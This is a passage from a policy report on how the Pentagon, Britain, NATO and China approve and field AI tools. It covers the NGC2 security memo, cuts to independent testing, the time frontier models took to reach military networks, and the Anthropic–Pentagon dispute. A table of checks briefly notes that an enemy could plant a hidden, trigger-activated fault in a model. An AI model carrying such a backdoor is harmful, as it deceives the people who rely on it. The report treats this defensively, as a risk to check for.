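The best-documented case for caution is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that gives soldiers and commanders live data from sensors and vehicles. On 18 July 2025, the Army announced a $99.6 million contract for a team led by the defence company Anduril to deliver a prototype in less than a year (Defense News, 2025).

Seven weeks later, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote an internal memo calling the prototype "very high risk". Chiulli was also its authorizing official. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describes the main faults:

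- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did, so someone could misuse classified information without leaving a record.
- The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security.
- One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

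Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Its partner Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, described the problems as resolved, but Pomerleau reported only that the Army said it had mitigated several.

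The memo is strong evidence that a fast project can neglect basic security, because the official responsible for accepting the risk wrote it. It is weaker evidence that approval should take a long time. Chiulli found the faults within seven weeks, and the memo warned that an intrusion was likely but did not report one. Flaws that have not yet been assessed may also prove harmless. None of the reported faults concerned the AI's accuracy.

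The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Congress had considered holding back half of the program's money until it had enough proof that the system worked. In June 2026 the Army awarded the first major contract after the prototype, choosing Anduril to lead work on the platform's shared data layer, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

By then the Army had changed how it checked the software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division is testing the platform, said that taking everything apart for security scans at the end "would take forever".

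This suggests the Army can do much of the security work during development. But the claims come from officials responsible for the program, and the checks they described to Axios were mostly about security. In the same exercise, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

### Fewer independent testers

Independent testers are supposed to catch problems that a program's own staff miss or would rather not report. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work for major weapons. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered deep cuts to the director's office, arguing that its "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times (2025).

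GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts the office's authorized civilian posts before and after the order:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

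The Office of Senator Warren (2026), a critic of the cuts, puts the starting figure at 126 in a letter that also cites GAO. By either figure, the testing office has recovered only a small part of what it lost. It has nearly as many cyber posts as before, but only about a quarter of its former land warfare posts.

The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 but only 173 in 2025. Remaining staff told GAO they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

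The gap may be widest for programs on the Pentagon's rapid route. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts will save money. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that the cuts could speed up delivery but risk the loss of independent oversight. Nobody has shown that the cuts have already let a faulty AI system through, and an office chatbot would probably never have been on the oversight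 list. But the test office has also removed its public annual reports from its website, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it is missing more faults.

The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. A shortage of testers can also delay programs that still need their approval.

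### The cost of waiting

The former intelligence officer linked civilian deaths to delayed software fixes in a podcast episode with Bryon Kroger, according to Carroll's endnotes. Kroger co-founded the Air Force software unit Kessel Run and now runs Rise8, which helps government customers deliver software faster, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Bryon Kroger. Rise8. Rethinking How Defense Software Gets Delivered*. Kroger therefore has direct experience of the problem and a commercial interest in solving it. Carroll writes only that civilians "may have died" because of the delays.

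Even if the claim is true, it supports approving fixes faster and is less relevant to how carefully the military should check a new system. When a fix is waiting for approval, the military already knows the current version is faulty, so delay also carries a risk. It may not yet know what could go wrong with a new tool.

Carroll's other example is Ukraine, which kept fighting through Russian cyberattacks by quickly adopting technology from American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and SpaceX. Carroll says Ukraine was able to adapt because of this speed, not because of long purchasing programs or compliance processes.

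Ukraine shows that a country can adopt commercial technology quickly in a major war and benefit from it. But Carroll gives no approval times and doesn't say which checks Ukraine skipped. Much of the technology was already in wide commercial use, so other customers had found many of its faults. Waiting was also far more dangerous for Ukraine, which faced an invasion, than it would be for an American office that wants a better chatbot. The same war shows the danger of weak security, since Russia's combined cyber and physical attacks on Ukraine's power grid caused an estimated five weeks of blackouts in total.

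The examples on each side are therefore mostly about different decisions. NGC2 supports checking access controls before a new system holds real secrets, while Kroger's account supports releasing urgent fixes quickly once a system is in use. An agency could do both. Neither example settles the harder cases, which are new AI tools that soldiers need urgently and testers don't yet understand.

### Which checks can wait

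A check can wait until after deployment if a mistake would do little harm, someone would notice it and the agency could undo it. By that standard, some checks can move and others can't:

| Check | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls and logs | No | A spy can copy secrets on the first day, and without logs nobody may find out |
| Source of the model and its training data | No | An enemy could have planted a fault that appears only when triggered |
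| Accuracy on independent data | Only repeat tests | Users need a first result to know whether the model is getting worse |
| Rare conditions | For tools whose output a person can check | A bad summary is easier to correct than a strike on the wrong target |
| Ease of use | Mostly | Many problems appear only in real use |
| Minor code flaws | Yes, with a deadline | The agency can fix them while it watches for attacks |
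| A way to isolate or withdraw the tool | No | Later checks help little if nobody can act on them |

An early version of NGC2 made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, a problem that testers might miss in an office. After commanders complained, the vendors changed the system so that soldiers log in once.

Postponed checks can easily go undone. The testing manual requires programs to detect and respond to changes in performance after deployment, but the Pentagon's record on continuous security monitoring is poor. The January AI memo requires monthly progress reports, but Courtney says these focus on new tools rather than old ones that may be getting worse. Courtney recommends automatic monitoring, quarterly joint reviews for the Pentagon's priority AI projects and yearly updates to the assurance case of every AI system in use. These measures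 would take testers' time every year that a system stays in service.

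## How long frontier models have taken to reach military users

In January 2026, the Pentagon made it a criterion for future purchases that models be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Only a few frontier models are publicly known to have reached military or intelligence users. The dates for five of them are incomplete, but most of the waits that can be measured lasted many months.

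| Model | Public release | Contract | Announcement | First unclassified use | First Secret or Top Secret use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on Microsoft's government clouds | 14 March 2023 | Unclear | May 2024 | Unclear | May 2024, before accreditation | About 420 days from release |
| Claude | Unclear for the first version used | July 2025 | 2024, with Palantir and Amazon | Approved in June 2025 | Late 2024 | Too few exact dates |
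| Gemini | Unclear for the version deployed | 14 July 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 9 December 2025 | Unclear | 148 days from contract |
| ChatGPT | Unclear for the version deployed | By 17 June 2025 | 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 440 days from contract, 203 from announcement |
| Grok | Unclear for the version deployed | 14 July 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 413 days from contract, 265 from announcement |

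For Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, "first unclassified use" means the day the model became available to the whole department on GenAI.mil. Small pilot groups may have used them earlier.

GPT-4, the early case, was released publicly in March 2023. Bloomberg reported 420 days later, in May 2024, that Microsoft had it running on a cloud cut off from the internet, so that US intelligence agencies could use it with Top Secret material. The agencies still had to test and accredit the model, so their full wait was longer than 420 days.

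Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was unusual in reaching classified use before it had approval for sensitive unclassified work or Anthropic had a direct contract with the Pentagon. It reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud, according to Fortune (2026). The later dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over Claude's removal from government. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, in March 2025. Claude received approval for impact levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified work, in June, and Anthropic signed its own agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in July.

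Anthropic also needed a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects itself. The vetting took 18 months, about twice the nine months expected from average clearance times for senior managers. This is one company's experience, but it supports the case for using an established host.

### How ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened with Gemini in December 2025. By then the Pentagon had certified the platform's tools for level 5, according to the War Department (2025), and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, but Claude was never added.

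OpenAI's path can be followed most closely:

| Date | Step | Days since the contract report |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | DefenseScoop reports the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI | 0 |
| 9 January 2026 | FedRAMP approves ChatGPT Enterprise at the Low level | 206 |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for GenAI.mil | 237 |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI announces FedRAMP's Moderate approval | 314 |
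| 16 June 2026 | OpenAI is reported to expect a debut in early July | 364 |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT opens on GenAI.mil | 440 |

The approval took less than the full 440 days. The 2025 contract was for a pilot program with the Pentagon's AI office on how frontier models could change its work, and no launch on GenAI.mil had been publicly announced. The 203 days from the February announcement are a better measure, although preparations must have started earlier.

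Readers could easily have mistaken *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) for a launch notice, because it announced "the deployment of a custom ChatGPT on GenAI.mil" months before the launch. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the early-July target. On 2 July, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users and the new models were still only planned (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT launched there about eight weeks late.

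There seems to be no official explanation for the missed date. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that approval followed months of security testing. This testing could plausibly have caused the delay, since level 5 has military requirements that ChatGPT's FedRAMP approvals did not cover. But Grok, from a different company, became available on the same day, so the Pentagon may have finished testing one model earlier and held it back for a joint launch, or both may have been waiting for work on the platform.

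Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the rollout gave about three million staff access to both models. Staff did not get every feature that commercial customers have. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT Mil, the military version, started with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with more features planned. One official told DefenseScoop in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as a way to connect the models to an email inbox.

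### Agreements for classified networks

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover level 6 and what the Pentagon calls level 7, which is not on the published scale but appears to mean Top Secret. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives no date by which any of the models would be in use.

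*Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story KSL published in May, reported that newer AI companies said the military had cut the time to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks to less than three months. It had previously taken 18 months or longer.

This would be a large improvement, but the companies are unnamed and it is unclear when the three months began. They might run from the contract to the first test on a classified network, or cover only installation on a host's approved servers. The earlier figure matches the length of Anthropic's facility clearance, which is a different process from approving a model. If the companies compared facility clearance with model approval, the real reduction in time is smaller.

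The eight companies also started from different positions. Amazon and Microsoft had long worked with the military in classified environments, while Nvidia and Reflection were new to it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that some OpenAI and SpaceX tools were already in use inside the department. A quick start for Microsoft would therefore be weak evidence of how long Reflection will need.

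OpenAI's case offers a partial check on the claim. The company announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic on 27 February 2026. By 10 September, troops were using ChatGPT and Grok in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting, and the Pentagon said Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". If that means at least two months, the switch was complete within about four and a half months of the deal, which is roughly consistent with what the suppliers told Reuters. But OpenAI was not new to classified systems, because its models had been on Microsoft's Top Secret cloud since 2024.

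### Testing the 30-day criterion

The GenAI.mil announcements make the 30-day criterion hard to test because they name products without giving model versions. Gemini for Government, for example, can run one Gemini model this month and a newer one the next. Counting from a product's first release would be unfair, because ChatGPT had been public for more than three and a half years when it reached GenAI.mil.

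ChatGPT and Grok were slow to reach the department's staff even counting only from 9 January 2026, when the secretary signed the AI strategy memo. Both were already on the market by then, and staff got them 234 days later. Gemini took 148 days from contract to launch, but that was before the memo, so that was the pace the Pentagon wanted to improve.

However, each of these cases involved a supplier's first model on the platform. A new supplier has to agree terms, pass security review and connect its service to the platform, and no company could do all of that within 30 days of releasing a model unless it had started long before. The memo's goal of keeping users on the latest models is more realistic for an approved supplier replacing one version with the next.

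Kelley reported that civilian agencies got GPT-5.6 in this way. Getting a new model onto classified networks is harder. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The ruling gives no figure for how long this takes, although that figure matters most for the 30-day criterion.

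Military versions such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil complicate the comparison further because they differ from the public products. Public products can refuse government users' prompts, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, found when it used the commercial version of Claude in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. If a company needs a month to adapt a model for the military, the Pentagon can't meet the deadline however fast its own officials work.

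The fastest known case involves Anthropic's Mythos model, which has advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic announced limited access to it on 7 April 2026, and news reports from around the middle of that month, which the court cited, indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. This was strange because the agency is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic only weeks earlier. Mythos was not yet public, so the 30-day criterion doesn't strictly apply, and the number of users is unclear. The case still suggests that an agency can adopt a model within weeks if it wants it badly enough.

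The Pentagon could settle most of the uncertainty about how long models take to reach military users by publishing when each version on GenAI.mil was released to the public and when staff could first use it. Gemini's dates would be the most useful, because it has been on the platform longest.

### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had applied throughout Claude's earlier military use.

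Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also said that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

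The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the military should decide how to use its tools within the law. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to that use.

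On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

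The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and signed it on 3 March. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and wrote that the company's conduct in the negotiations and the press had made the risk unacceptable.

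The technical part of that argument proved weak. According to undisputed evidence before the court, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company to supply sound models in future. A military buyer can reasonably ask this, since pre-deployment tests can miss hidden faults, but the question applies to every supplier.

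### Removing and replacing Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to do the same.

The military missed that date. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the Pentagon kept to that plan, the full move took almost seven months, despite orders from the president and the secretary.

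Installing another model was probably a small part of the work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the swap itself at minutes and cited a person close to Palantir who said it was simple. Staff then had to rebuild the connections between the model and other software, and the replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes there "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

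Users also have to relearn what to check. People who worked with Claude for months know which prompts fail and which answers need checking. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better than the alternatives. Michael later said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Neither side has published a comparison, and Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic.

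Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Michael conceded that relying on one model was a mistake, and said it would have been one even without the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. If the Pentagon had approved a second model earlier, it would not have had to bring in substitutes while it was removing Claude.

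### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond, and that the designation did not meet the requirements of the supply-chain law behind it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which the judge cited as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

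The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and challenges to that designation go to a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, that court declined to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, it upheld the designation. The majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

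Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

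A court victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to put Claude back on military networks. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers. If the Pentagon chose Claude again, its staff would have to reconnect the model to their software and test the latest version.

### Why models arrived late or left

Claude's absence from GenAI.mil is the clearest case of contract terms keeping a model off a military platform. When the talks began, Claude already had approval for level 5 data, the level at which GenAI.mil operates, and Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. Some technical work on the platform probably remained, but the dispute was over permitted uses, so a faster authority to operate would not have helped.

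Agreeing on terms may have taken time with OpenAI too. Scientific American reported that the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand for full flexibility on classified networks, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash. Its models still reached Maven, so the Pentagon was apparently willing to accept some written restrictions from a supplier. Without seeing both contracts, it is hard to say how far those restrictions differed from what Anthropic wanted.

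Technical review is the most likely cause of ChatGPT's wait after February, but the evidence for this is weaker. "Months of security testing" could mean that a team worked full time or that the service spent much of that time waiting for review. The Pentagon hasn't published the tests' start date or findings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 203 days helped make the service safer.

Politics forced out a model that many users wanted to keep, but it also appears to have sped up the approval of others. Newer suppliers say their approvals went faster after the break with Anthropic. If officials cut the wait from 18 months to three without dropping important checks, most of the old wait was avoidable. But they may have accepted risks they would once have spent months examining, and the suppliers who reported the faster times would have little reason to say so.

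## Approval in Britain, NATO, China and Russia

If the United States and another state shared an AI tool, the other state would have to approve it too, and its officials would not have to accept the Pentagon's decisions. Even American officials often refuse to rely on one another's security files. Britain and NATO have published enough to show how America's close allies approve and buy software. The public evidence on China is mostly rules and requests for bids, and the evidence on Russia is even more limited.

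### Britain's move away from accreditation

Until 2023, a new British defence system needed an approval much like the American authority to operate (ATO). Under the Ministry of Defence's *Rule 10*, since withdrawn, an official called an accreditor had to accept a plan for dealing with the system's risks before the system could hold any official information. The ministry stopped accrediting new projects on 28 July 2023, according to its *CyDR Defence Industry Cyber Security Assurance and Risk Balance Case processes*. Existing accreditations remain valid until their expiry dates.

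The replacement is called Secure by Design. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2023) says the ministry had spent a year trying it out with 40 programmes. The ministry's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023), a notice to its suppliers, makes each project's senior responsible owner accountable for security throughout the system's life. The Pentagon, by contrast, keeps security decisions away from the officials who have to deliver the system.

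A British project starts with a sponsor, who describes the system's purpose, users and data, and arranges a first risk assessment. The owner then decides how much risk is acceptable, within the ministry's limits. The project team appoints a security lead, chooses controls and writes the security requirements into its contracts. The team can use the same NIST catalogue of controls as the Pentagon. It also keeps a risk register, which it must review at least every three months.

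The former accreditors have become cyber security assessors, who check the team's work independently. Before the system handles ministry data or goes live, the team must show both the owner and the assessor that the remaining risk is within the agreed limit. It must also fix anything that doesn't meet the requirements. British projects therefore still must pass a security check, though nobody issues an accreditation at the end.

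The main difference is that a British team deals with security from the beginning. Carroll's drone swarm lost months because nobody noticed a missing document until the file reached the official. A team that reviews its risks every quarter should find such a gap much sooner. But an owner under pressure to deliver may be tempted to accept too much risk, so a lot depends on how firmly the assessor objects.

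It is unclear whether Secure by Design is faster than accreditation. The Ministry of Defence reported in its two-year review, *Secure by Design* (2025), that it had moved beyond "a checklist mentality" and that its experts now advise projects. It gave no figures on how long projects took before or after the change.

A project that needs to break standard policy must make a "risk balance case". Ministry staff decide who needs to be involved, and those people comment. An assessor then reviews the case, a senior colleague makes a final assessment, and the ministry's senior information risk owner or a delegate approves it. The ministry's public guidance sets no deadline for this process. A device that a rival state had helped to build would probably need a risk balance case.

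Ending accreditation may also complicate approval by allies. An American official who wants to rely on British work would look for a British official's formal decision, but new defence projects no longer receive one in the old form. The American would instead have to read the risk register and the assessor's findings, which takes more effort than checking a certificate.

### British contracting times

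Britain publishes better figures on contracts than on security. In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, defence minister Pollard (2025) said that major projects such as tanks, frigates and aircraft took six years on average to reach a contract, and upgrades such as new sensors took three. The UK Defence Journal, a news site, explains that this time runs from identifying a requirement to placing a supplier under contract, so it excludes building, testing and delivering the system.

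On 1 April 2026 the ministry began to sort its equipment purchases into three groups, each with its own target:

| Type of purchase | Earlier average | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Major platforms | Six years | Two years |
| Upgrades, including communications and sensors | Three years | One year |
| Commercial technology, such as drones | Not given | Three-month cycles |

Pollard told Parliament in November 2025 that the ministry had set no timescale for meeting these targets. It is also unclear how long the biggest purchases take now. Rupert Pearce, who runs defence procurement as National Armaments Director, told MPs in July 2026 that the ministry was trying to cut big programmes from four years to two (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He may have meant a different group of programmes, but if four years is the right average, the planned saving is only half as large.

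Most AI software would go through a quicker route called Commercial X, which handles digital purchases under £50 million. Pearce thought the average purchase there took four to six months. Two weeks earlier, the ministry's top civil servant had told Parliament that awarding a contract took 50 days, down from 57 the year before, according to *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Defence* (2026), a summary on Beyond the Vote, a site that tracks Parliament. Both figures could be right if the 50 days start when the ministry invites bids and Pearce was counting from the first request. The ministry has supported 970 contracts through Commercial X since 2023, so either average would be based on many purchases.

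The Ministry of Defence hopes to get some AI tools into use within a year. A new taskforce, Rapid AI Delivery (RAID), has £100 million over four years and is supposed to deliver results in sprints of six to nine months, according to *The Defence Investment Plan*. The government announced the taskforce only in June 2026, so its first sprint may not have finished. The ministry was also due to open a first version of a defence-wide cloud for Secret data later in 2026. New AI tools could then inherit some of the cloud's safeguards, as they can in America.

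### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO's military command bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025 to help its headquarters combine data and plan operations. The alliance has more than 30 members, so the purchase might look like the best available example of many states adopting one AI tool.

NATO acquired Maven, Palantir's AI system for military planning, six months after outlining the requirement, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, a statement by NCIA, the agency that made the purchase. NCIA called this one of the quickest purchases in the alliance's history. The parties finalised the deal on 25 March 2025, and NATO expected to start using Maven within 30 days of the announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The announcement came on 14 April, so NATO expected to start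 by mid-May, about seven weeks after the deal and less than eight months after it outlined the requirement.

NATO appears to have installed the system roughly as planned. Janes, a defence publisher, later reported that Maven was in place at the supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a second headquarters in the Netherlands. A British admiral told Janes that NATO had only begun to understand what the system could do, so installation came well before full use.

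The purchase was quick partly because NATO did not hold a competition. Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy directly from Palantir and that nine member states were already using Maven. American commands also relied on it heavily. NATO could therefore learn from these users' several years of experience, which would not exist for a new tool.

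NATO's Maven deal was also a single purchase by one command. The members agreed to let NATO buy Maven for its own headquarters, but did not each approve it for their national networks. A French or Turkish ministry that wanted Maven would still have to follow its own rules. NATO did not say how much of the eight months it spent on security approval, or whether it relied on American security work.

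The case shows that allies can agree on a common tool within months if it is mature, one organisation runs it and the members trust the country that made it. Two rivals would lack that trust, and each would want to control the tool or at least stop the other from controlling it.

### China's two sets of protection rules

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires organisations to protect their networks under a graded scheme that the Ministry of Public Security oversees. Operators grade each system from 1 to 5, according to how much harm an attack on it could do to citizens, public order or national security. They must register systems at grade 2 or above with the police.

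Under China's 2007 measures for this scheme, an approved organisation had to test a grade 3 system at least once a year and a grade 4 system every six months. The police had ten working days to issue a certificate if the operator's papers met the requirements. An operator could file those papers up to 30 days after a new system had started running, so it did not have to wait for approval first, unlike a Pentagon program, which has to wait for its ATO. China has since updated the scheme, and new technical standards took effect in December 2019.

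Systems that hold state secrets come under separate rules, although English translations often call both schemes "graded protection". The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees these systems, which are graded to match China's three levels of secrecy. Under the 2007 measures, an authorised body had to test the finished system, and the operator needed permission from the secrecy authorities before using it. This is much closer to an ATO. The measures also told operators to choose Chinese security products in principle, and a state-authorised laboratory had to test those products.

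An American AI company would therefore be at a disadvantage before anyone examined its product. A tool that a Chinese and an American company had built together would face the same disadvantage, unless Chinese officials made an exception.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) may follow its own procedures, because the Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The ten-day deadline for civilian paperwork is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI tool would wait for approval on a secret military network.

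### What the PLA's notices show

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from CSET, where Carroll also works, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many required the supplier to finish within three to six months of signing the contract.

Most of the requests involved small budgets, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues think many were for trials or prototypes, with low expectations for any single project. The deadlines are only what the PLA asked for. The requests don't show whether suppliers met those deadlines, whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them.

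Others would struggle to check this work. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. They used a language model to help find and translate the requests, then compared the translations they analysed with the Chinese originals. The collection excludes classified purchases, so it may miss the projects that need the strictest security approval.

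The PLA buys from outside the traditional defence industry. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. About three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it analysed were not traditional defence vendors. But many requests barred companies with less than three years in business, which would exclude some of the newest AI firms. The PLA does make exceptions, since it has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023.

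DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that by March, a military unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek's models. In August, another unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths.

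*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the American think tank the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of PLA procurement notices that named DeepSeek within six months. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen, plus one that named Alibaba's Qwen model. Reuters could not verify all the notices that Jamestown had seen. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so even dozens would be a tiny share of the total.

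By June 2025, at least one Chinese defence contractor had claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek model for analysing public information, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025). If the contractor used R1, it delivered the tool within five months of the model's release. But the claim comes from the seller, and a tool that works with public information may need only light security approval.

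The PLA's preference for domestic technology affects the hardware as well as the model. Cheung and Lau report that 100 Trust, a private company that is one of the biggest winners of DeepSeek contracts, is cleared for classified work and bases its computers mainly on Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick found that many notices required Chinese technology, but hundreds specified advanced American-designed chips. One notice, from May 2025, was for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States bars from export to China. Some units seem willing to choose foreign products that work better, at least for research.

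### Whether China is faster

The PLA's short contract deadlines are a poor measure of how quickly China approves AI tools. They run from when the parties sign a contract to when the supplier finishes, so they leave out the time before the contract and any later wait for permission to use the tool on a secret network. People who want the Pentagon to move faster often point to China, and Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA's deadlines should encourage American reform.

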